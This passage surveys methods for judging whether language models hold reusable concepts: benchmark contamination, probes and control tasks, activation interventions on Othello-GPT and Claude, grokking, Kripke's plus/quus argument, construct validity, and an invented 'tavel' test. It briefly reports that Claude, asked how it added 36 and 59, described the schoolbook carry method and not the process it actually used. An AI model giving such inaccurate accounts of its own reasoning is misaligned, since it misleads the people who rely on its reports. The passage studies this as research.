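Training can also make a supposedly new game familiar. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record, but Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format had become public. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

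This resembles what Wu and colleagues saw in 2023, when models did well in familiar conditions and worse after a change. Ning thinks the pattern could come from training on similar games, though his tests cannot show what data Anthropic used. One disappointing game is weak evidence, and we cannot infer from these results how Astra would do on Witness.

### How a successful player might represent the rules

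ARC Prize reports that Astra modeled unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to record the state of a game and plan its moves. In 2021, Santoro and colleagues saw little sign that language models created new conventions in pursuit of a goal, but Astra's shorthand is a clear example of such a convention. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which would be very difficult without predicting what an action will do.

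Stored pairs don't explain this success well, because the scored games were not public and a player has to discover the rules while playing. A bundle of heuristics is harder to rule out. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately relies on basic knowledge that people bring to any such game, so its rules are often new combinations of familiar elements. The generator behind *ConceptARC at Scale* can reproduce every original ConceptARC puzzle from a shared set of layouts, selections and actions, so a program that searched through combinations of these components could solve many of them.

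A program that fills in every grid correctly might use one procedure to find what is inside any kind of container, or it might use separate procedures for rectangles, circles and other shapes. Only the first design would reuse a single representation of "inside". Testing the program on new kinds of container would reveal some missing procedures, but never all of them.

Comparing the scores of different systems is also a poor guide to whether a model has formed a concept. VARC, a model that the researchers trained from scratch on generated puzzles, got 38.5% of the "inside and outside" grids right, compared with 33.8% for the language model GPT-OSS-120B. But across all 16 concepts, VARC scored 17.6% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.4%. VARC's lead on "inside and outside" could come from a better representation of "inside" or from more training on puzzles with boxes.

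Asking a model to explain its rule does not settle whether it applies one concept to every shape, because it could write "inside" every time while using a different procedure for each shape.

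## Looking inside the model for a representation that is reused

Researchers can study a language model's computation as well as its answers. They can record every activation while the model processes a prompt. They can also change some activations and let the rest of the computation continue, which nobody can do nearly as precisely with a human brain. But the recordings are long lists of numbers, with no labels showing which numbers concern containers or debts.

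Suppose the claim is that a model has a single representation of "inside" and uses it for both rectangles and circles. Internal evidence for this must show that some activation encodes the information that one thing is inside another, that the model uses this information to produce its answer, and that the same activation is used this way across different shapes, wordings and tasks. The third condition rules out a model with a separate procedure for each shape, which could meet the first two because each procedure could encode and use the information in its own way.

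### Reading information with a probe

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. To test whether a model encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, they run the model on many labeled sentences, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe on most of these records. If the probe predicts accurately on the remaining sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

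Unfortunately the probe learns too. A powerful one, given enough examples, might work out the property by itself from activations that do little more than identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language network older than today's models, to label each word of a text with one of 45 parts of speech. They also set a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a randomly chosen label. "Dog" might always count as a preposition and "the" as a plural noun. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

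selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, while a probe with a hidden layer can combine them in more complicated ways. The two labelled parts of speech about equally well, but the more complicated probe did almost as well on random labels, so its high score is poor evidence about ELMo. Comparing accuracy on real and random labels can also change which layer looks important. Linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between their accuracy on real and random labels was larger on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it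 easier to recognise the word itself.

Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so memorising the labels is the best possible strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that got 74.48% on random labels and so looked unselective, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success with random labels must come from the probe alone. An activation that identifies the word is useful for any task that depends on the word, even if the labels are random.

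Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. To control for this, the labels were shuffled among states from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

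Even if a probe is selective, the model may contain the information without using it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But if the activations only recorded the moves, a probe that had learned the rules of Othello could have computed the board from them, and Othello-GPT might have had no representation of the board.

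### Changing an activation

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board information that a probe finds in its activations, researchers edited those activations so that the probe would read one square as a different colour. They then let the network choose its next move. Millière and Buckner report that its choice changed to a move that was legal on the altered board. The list of previous moves was the same as before, so the network must have been using the edited activations.

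In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes three criteria that such an experiment must show are met before an activation is called a representation. The activation must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activation to misrepresent the property.

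To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can remove it and see whether performance suffers in the way they would expect. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing the information about grammatical number makes the model equally likely to choose either verb, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, it still makes the verb agree with "man", so the intervention has disturbed something else, probably the tense.

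Harding states the requirement in terms of probes. Let *h* be the list of activations, *a*(*h*) the same list after the intervention, and *g*(*h*) the probabilities that a probe for number assigns to "singular" and "plural". Entropy, written *H*, measures how uncertain those probabilities are. The intervention should make the probe less certain:

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)).

For example, if the probe goes from 99% "singular" to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. The entropy has to rise for every probe that plausibly reads the activations the way the model does. Otherwise the researcher may remove the information that one probe relies on, leave intact what the model relies on, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammatical number. Probes for other properties should give almost the same predictions as before.

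No experiment can fully satisfy this definition, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding treats it as an ideal and holds that a claim is better supported the closer an experiment comes to meeting it. How close the experiment must come depends partly on what one wants to explain. A finding that holds up across several probes and in a comparison with random changes of the same size is more credible than one that holds up under a single probe.

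Harding's criterion of misrepresentation uses the opposite kind of intervention, which corrects an activation. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can shift the activation until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activation probably misrepresented the word.

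*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a limited domain. It also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task, which makes the claims less general. This restriction matters for concepts because a model could pass Harding's tests for grammatical number when it chooses verbs, yet rely on something unrelated when it chooses pronouns. To test for reuse, a researcher has to take an activation from one prompt and see whether it serves the same function in another.

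### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for reused representations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have memorised the connection between Dallas, capitals and Austin, or it may first identify the state and then recall its capital.

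Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most serve several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates Claude's activations with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. A more direct path from Dallas also led to "Austin".

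The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, Claude produced something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

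If Claude had only stored the Dallas sentence with the answer "Austin", there would be no intermediate step where California could replace Texas. The swap is therefore good evidence that Claude uses the same features for a state in more than one prompt. It doesn't show how often Claude works this way. The researchers present the case as proof that the mechanism exists, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some replacements that were not US states also needed a stronger intervention. And since the shortcut operated alongside the two steps, one answer can depend on both memory and a reused representation.

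### One concept in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues looked for representations shared between languages by asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so the overlap was large but the three computations were not identical.

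The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with English features for "hot", Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning. The synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal activation, and the researchers used six times. Intervening that strongly shows that the later stages can use the features, but it reveals less about how much the features contribute in ordinary use.

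Two prompts about size could be a special case, so the researchers also compared the features that were active for whole paragraphs and their translations. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of active features, the overlap is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Overlap between two languages is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either, so 60 shared features out of 100 would give an overlap of 0.6. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. English still had a privileged place, because the shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

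In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025), Clément Dumas and colleagues changed the concept a model expressed separately from the language it used. They recorded activations while the model translated a word in one prompt, then inserted them while it translated a different word between other languages. Suppose the first prompt asks for the Italian for "book" and the second for the Chinese for "lemon". Depending on where they inserted the activations, they could get the Chinese for "book" or the Italian for "lemon".

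They also averaged the activations for one concept over several languages before inserting them, and translation improved. If each language had its own unrelated code for "lemon", averaging would have mixed those codes together and should have made translation worse. Averaging probably preserved what the languages had in common and cancelled some of their differences.

A model can have both this common code and a purely verbal mechanism. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Sheridan Feucht and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. Some heads copy text token by token, as a model must to repeat a meaningless string. Others copy the meaning of a whole word and are important for translation. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models tended to paraphrase passages they would otherwise have repeated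 exactly. A model that repeats a sentence verbatim may therefore also represent its meaning, but the repetition is not evidence that it does.

### Concepts the model is ready to name

The examples of translation and state capitals each involve only one kind of task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations used in many kinds of tasks, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from words the model was disposed to say, whether or not it went on to say them.

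Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's later output. For layer ℓ, they computed the average

*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ],

where *h*_ℓ is the list of activations at that layer, *h*_final is the list at the last layer, and the average covers later positions in the text and a thousand varied prompts. Averaging picks out what an activation tends to make the model say in general, and leaves out effects peculiar to one context. The result assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction among the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

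In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model then named soccer. Next, they swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions. If "Soccer" had a strength of 5 and "Rugby" a strength of 1, the swap would make them 1 and 5 and change nothing else. After the swap, the model named rugby instead.

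They repeated this across fourteen categories, each time with a replacement that was not originally among the model's ten most likely answers. To see whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activations, they also recorded the model's overall activation pattern for each concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The table gives the share of trials in which the replacement became one of the model's five most likely answers.

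| What the researchers exchanged | Success |
|---|---|
| The directions found by the lens | 88% |
| The part of each concept's pattern inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

The part inside the J-space typically made up only 6 to 7% of the variance in a concept's pattern, and the researchers had scaled all the changes to the same size. When they also prevented the part outside from affecting the J-space later, the outside part's success rate fell to zero.

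When a model claims to have thought of an animal, the lens, unlike a transcript, can show a candidate before the model names it. But the reading in the sport experiment came immediately before the answer, so it doesn't establish that the model had settled on soccer any earlier. As the researchers acknowledge, it is also unsurprising that directions chosen for their effect on words affect words.

Tasks that the model performs silently are a better test. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in the text. In another test, the model read the same passage before answering one of two questions. When it had to supply the next word, its answer matched the tense of the passage, but "past" did not appear in the lens. "Past" did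 appear when the model had to say when the events took place. The model used the tense in both cases, but only the question about time led it to represent the tense in a form it could report.

According to Anthropic's summary of the research, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can reuse it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still produced fluent, grammatical text and recalled simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. Fluency and simple recall are therefore weak evidence that a model is using these shared representations. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, such as "France", so it misses many others, such as "a debt that both parties have forgotten".

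### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Other studies have found mechanisms that look much more like a bundle of heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced most of several language models' accuracy on simple arithmetic to a small set of neurons. Each neuron responded to a simple numerical pattern and made answers that fitted it more likely. For 226 − 68, one neuron might boost answers between 150 and 180 and another might boost answers that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and further rules can narrow these to 158. No neuron carries out subtraction, and the rules work in no particular order.

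Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude, which added 36 and 59 using two paths. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to determine that the answer ended in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude did not describe this process but gave the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1.

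Yet the feature for 6 and 9 was also active in an unexpected place, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, and predicting the year requires adding 36 to 1959, which again involves adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A rule that computes something narrow can therefore be used in quite different texts, so "bundle of heuristics" and "reused representation" may both describe the same model.

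Such a rule still has limits. One that links 7 and 8 to an answer ending in 5, for example, fails in base nine.

### From memorised sums to rotations

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that went from memorizing answers to using a general method. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got the training pairs right but failed on the others, and it became accurate on those only much later in training. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

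The method it learned is easier to follow modulo 10, where only the last digit of a sum counts, so 7 + 5 gives 2. A network that had memorised 30 of the 100 pairs would have no answer for the other 70. A network that instead placed the digits around a dial, 36° apart, could work out a sum by adding angles. With 7 at 252° and 5 at 180°, the total is 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2.

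The network works with cosines and sines of the angles and can combine them by a rule from trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

For 7 and 5, this is (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31, which is the cosine of 72°. A matching rule gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by how close it lies to the combined angle:

score(*c*) = cos(36° × (7 + 5 − *c*)).

The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.81, which is close enough to risk a mistake. A second dial with steps of 108° separates the correct answer from its neighbours.

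| Possible answer | Dial with 36° steps | Dial with 108° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The real network used several such dials for its 113 numbers. Nanda and colleagues found these dials in its weights and activations, and intervened on them to confirm that the network's answers depended on them.

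The network's answers to new pairs improved suddenly, but the change inside it was gradual. It first memorised the training pairs, then built up the rotations while the memorised answers were still in place, and finally lost the memorised answers. During the middle period, its answers to new pairs were still poor, so they did not reveal the general method forming inside. Training also penalised large weights, which favoured the rotations because they need less weight than a long list of separate sums.

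This is the clearest case, though a very small one, of a network moving from a fixed mapping to a computation that works for every input. The network reuses its rotations for all 12,769 pairs, but it has only one task, written in only one way. It can't compare two numbers to find the larger or use a sum to work out a bill. So although it no longer depends on stored answers, what it has learned doesn't meet the definition of a concept.

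### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict a whole domain accurately without finding the principle behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. Isaac Newton explained such orbits by a force

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

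The researchers trained the network further to predict forces. They reasoned that a network that already represented Newtonian mechanics should learn this easily and extend it correctly, but this one did not. The formulas they found to describe its predictions made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned heuristics specific to its original task.

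The result is a reason not to conclude that a model has learned a general principle just because its predictions are accurate. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits before Newton formulated his law of gravity, so predicting positions doesn't require a representation of force. But the network may have represented something useful about orbits that the further training didn't use. It also wasn't trained on physics texts, so the result may not hold for language models, which can quote Newton's law and may or may not apply it.

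Othello-GPT falls between the orbit network and the rotations. Its representation of the board guides its moves, but Millière and Buckner cite later research suggesting that it works out the board with many local rules that sometimes conflict. Testing only whether the network uses the representation would miss these rules, which researchers can find by testing whether it handles every position consistently.

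### Robins, penguins and the category of birds

People's concepts also have an internal structure. Most people regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, though they know both are birds. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues compared this structure with the embeddings of a range of language models, using classic psychological data on how people sort items into categories and how typical they find each item.

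The models' broad categories matched people's well. Items people group as birds or furniture also tended to lie close together in the models. Within a category, though, an item's closeness to the category name was a poor guide to how typical people found it. Shani and colleagues think models compress information more aggressively than people do and lose fine distinctions that people keep. Xu and colleagues found closer agreement with human ratings, but they used activations from a late layer, which, unlike embeddings, depend on the whole prompt.

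Shani and colleagues measured what the embeddings contain but did not intervene to test what the models use. A model might represent typicality in later layers, when a sentence calls for it. Even if it never did, it could still infer that a penguin lays eggs and has feathers, and on Brandom's view those inferences would matter more to whether it has the concept than ranking the penguin below the robin as a typical bird.

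## Reaching a verdict that the evidence can bear

Researchers can ask a model only finitely many questions and record only finitely many activations, but a claim that it has a concept also covers untested cases. Someone who says a model has the concept of addition expects it to add numbers it has never been given. According to a well-known philosophical argument, past behaviour can never justify this expectation.

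### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke published the argument in 1982 and credited it, with reservations, to the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, it starts with a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

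*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Kripke agreed that the sceptic's suggestion that the person meant quus is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and Kripke could find none.

One reply is that the person would have answered 125 all along if anyone had asked. But nobody lives long enough to add every pair of numbers, so the sceptic can choose a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to add. The reply also leaves no room for mistakes. On this view, someone who regularly answers "10" to 6 + 5 and "11" to 6 + 6 would be correctly calculating something else rather than adding badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists simplicity among the other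 answers Kripke rejected. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is any such fact.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models, with the training text in place of the person's past sums. They conclude that no number of correct answers to new questions establishes that a model has learned the rule.

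The argument works equally well against people, so it is not an objection to language models in particular. Kripke's own solution was that we may say someone means plus by "plus" if their answers agree with ours in enough cases. Barman and colleagues think this solution helps people more than models, because other speakers continually correct a person, while a test only checks a model against a fixed list of answers. That is true of benchmarks, but users also correct chatbots, and developers retrain them.

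The practical remedy is to test for particular rival rules, using questions to which they and the concept give different answers. For example, sums in base nine would expose a model that always carries at ten. This works only for rivals that somebody has thought of, so a tester should start with those there is some reason to suspect, which excludes quus.

A more realistic rival is a rule that works only for short numbers. Barman and colleagues gave ten open models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and told them to write down every step. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. This looks like a rule that gives out, but it may be mostly an accumulation of slips. A model that gets five digits right 90% of the time, and is no worse at later digits, would get 35 digits right

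0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

of the time. Most of the decline is therefore what one would expect from a system that follows the right rule and slips on about 2% of the digits. A quus-like rule would produce an abrupt drop instead. The researchers do report such drops when models have to add numbers longer than any they were trained to add.

### Contaminated tests

New questions are useful only if the model has not seen them, or close copies of them, in its training data. When it has, the test is contaminated. Developers usually check for contamination by searching the data for matching text, which misses paraphrases. For example, "Ana lent Ben £20 and he has repaid £5" shares few words with "Of the twenty pounds Ben had from Ana, five have gone back", but anyone who has seen one question answered has in effect seen the other.

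In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3 for duplicates of benchmark items, then trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models on such duplicates. Scores also rose on other items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that only resembled the test items did not have this effect. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded duplicates could raise scores on the other items about as much as exact copies, or more. Holding back half of a benchmark is therefore not a reliable safeguard if reworded versions of the other half are in circulation.

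Translating a question also does not make it new to a model that has already seen the original. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that matching surface text does not easily catch translated copies.

People outside the laboratory cannot search a closed model's training data, so they have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour, for example from an unusually high probability for the exact wording of a test item. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that such methods solved only 201 of 335 detection problems. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, can conceal earlier contamination. A detector can therefore reveal a problem but never prove that there is none, as *Benchmark Contamination*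 (2026) points out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that any report of "no contamination detected" state the method used and the access the testers had. Laboratories can search their own data, but their filters may miss reworded copies of test items.

The best remedy is to write new questions, preferably about an invented concept. Once published, though, they can enter the next model's training data. Even an entirely new question can test something other than the concept.

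### Failure without lack of competence

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which is its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may fail an exam despite knowing the subject. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain that researchers apply this distinction to models almost entirely in one direction, discounting successes and taking failures at face value.

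They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence, one of which is an extra demand in the task. In a 2024 study, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models could tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". In one version, the model had to say which sentence was better by answering "1" or "2". In the other, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results, so some models were sensitive to the grammar but bad at reporting it. Tokenisation can also hide competence, since a model that receives "metaphysics" in three pieces may miscount its letters without lacking the concept of a letter.

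Another obstacle is too little computation. Users can choose how many times Huginn-0125, an experimental model, repeats its internal steps. In one test, it completed a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more.

Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another, as memorised answers did in the network that learned addition modulo 113.

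A tester can deal with a suspected obstacle by removing it without changing the concept, or by keeping the format and substituting a concept the model has already shown it can use. But someone could find an excuse for every failure, so Millière and Rathkopf require that the obstacle reduces performance and that overcoming it is not part of the ability being tested. The second condition can be hard to apply. In the dispute over scrambled alphabets, both sides could agree that GPT-4 counted badly and still disagree about whether counting is part of the ability to solve letter-string analogies.

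### Human standards

Researchers can also judge models unfairly when the models succeed. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks competence because it works differently from people. They hold that what matters is how general the model's method is. A lookup table of sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot answer a sum it does not contain, but a network with a strange procedure that works for all numbers would be.

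This principle matters in the adding experiment, where Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of them. The model therefore often failed to carry out the procedure it was given, which counts against its ability to follow a stated rule. But it may have found the sums in another way, so this failure does not show that it cannot add. The principle is harder to apply to a bundle of heuristics, which is more general than a table but less general than a full procedure. Millière and Rathkopf do not say how general a method must be.

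Comparisons between language models and people need equal conditions. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

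People might also fail the standard set for a model. Giving them the same items will show this, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 32.4% of the articles it reviewed compared a benchmark's results with a human baseline. Human scores are of limited use, though. If people get only 70% of the items right, the items may be ambiguous or the standard too high. Even if people get everything right and a model does not, the model may have the concept but have trouble with the format.

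The opposite bias is anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit models with human qualities too readily. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, found that anthropomorphic terms are common and increasingly so in research on language models. They question several assumptions, including the assumption that tests made for people suit models, whose abilities need not occur together as people's do.

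### Whether a test measures the concept

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. About half of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

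Any test of concepts has to rely on a contested definition, because Brandom, Harnad and Butlin would each require something different. A tester can at least choose a criterion beforehand and claim only what that criterion supports.

A test must also measure the concept and as little else as possible. Bean and colleagues point out that a model can reason correctly about a problem in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems, and still get it wrong through bad arithmetic. They suggest accepting a formula as the answer and having a program calculate the result.

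Using problems from GSM8K, Barman and colleagues asked models to write a general formula for one problem and then apply it to another with the same structure but a different story and different numbers. Two models had solved the second problem almost equally well when asked directly, but one did better than the other on this task.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the second problem directly | 91.6% | 90.2% |
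| Apply the formula from the first problem | 86.9% | 72.0% |
| Apply it to much larger or more awkward numbers | 43.5% | 30.4% |

The second row shows a difference that the direct questions did not. The third row is harder to interpret because the models did the arithmetic themselves. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 problems but applied it correctly in only 90 of them when the numbers were hardest. It may not have treated the formula as general, or it may have substituted the numbers correctly but multiplied them wrongly.

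Using several tests helps to separate a concept from the peculiarities of any one test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two conditions from psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). For example, three tests of the concept of a debt should agree more closely with each other than with a spelling test. Neither condition is conclusive. Tests that share a flaw will also agree, and scores on unrelated tests may rise together because larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

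### Cut-offs and samples

If a model correctly answers 83% of varied questions about debts, whether it has the concept of debt may depend on an arbitrary cut-off. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* mentions the possibility that there is no determinate fact about how our existing concepts of the mind apply to language models. A tester can still set a cut-off for a stated purpose, such as deciding whether the model may answer customers' questions about loans. Setting it before the test prevents the tester from moving it to suit the result, but does not make it less arbitrary, so the tester should always report the score with the verdict.

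Verdicts on a whole model have a further weakness. Suppose that a model lacks 26% of all concepts, and that a tester picks ten concepts at random. The chance that the model has all ten is

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%.

Ten successes in a row are just compatible with a model that lacks 26% of all concepts, and it would take about 60 to lower that figure to 5%. Both figures assume that the tested concepts were chosen at random, but nobody has a list of all concepts to choose from. Testers tend to pick concepts with clear definitions, such as debts and prime numbers, and a model might do much worse on concepts such as tact or elegance. A careful verdict specifies the concepts tested, the version of the model and the conditions of the test.

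### The tavel test

The following test puts these remedies together. The word, the test and all its results are invented.

A tavel is a borrowed thing that was returned in better condition than when it was lent. The model gets this definition in its prompt, followed by a short story and the question of whether the thing in the story is a tavel. The test has five blocks of 40 yes-or-no items.

| Block | Example | Answer |
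|---|---|---|
| Plain cases | Mia borrows a bicycle with a flat tyre, repairs the tyre and returns the bicycle. | Yes |
| Lures | Mia buys a rusty bicycle, repairs it and returns to its old owner, who buys it back. | No |
| Unfamiliar domains | A beekeeper lets a neighbour keep a weak hive for the summer. It comes home strong. | Yes |
| Another language | The story about the flat tyre, in Finnish | Yes |
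| Changed definition | The story about the flat tyre, after a notice that a tavel must now come back in worse condition | No |

Some of the lures are misleading in the opposite way. For example, "Leo's tent was mouldy when Mia took it camping. She brought it back clean and dry" describes a tavel without using any of the main words in the definition.

Half the correct answers in each block are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 20. The prompt for the last block contains both definitions and an instruction that only the second now applies. Every item in that block has a different answer under each definition, so the tester leaves out things that come back unchanged, which are not tavels under either.

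The tester puts each item in a new conversation so the model cannot learn the task from earlier items. One group of people answers the items beforehand, and the tester removes any they disagree about. A second group takes the finished test under the same conditions as the model. The tester also asks the model simple questions in the same format, such as "Did Mia own the bicycle?" If it gets those wrong, it may have trouble with the stories or with yes-or-no answers, and its mistakes about tavels mean little. For the Finnish block, the model also has to translate each story.

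A model that guesses will get about 20 of 40 right. The probability that it gets 27 or more is

P(27 or more) = Σ C(40, *k*) / 2⁴⁰ for *k* from 27 to 40 ≈ 0.02,

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* items right. With five blocks there are five chances to be lucky, and a guessing model will reach 27 in at least one of them about 9% of the time.
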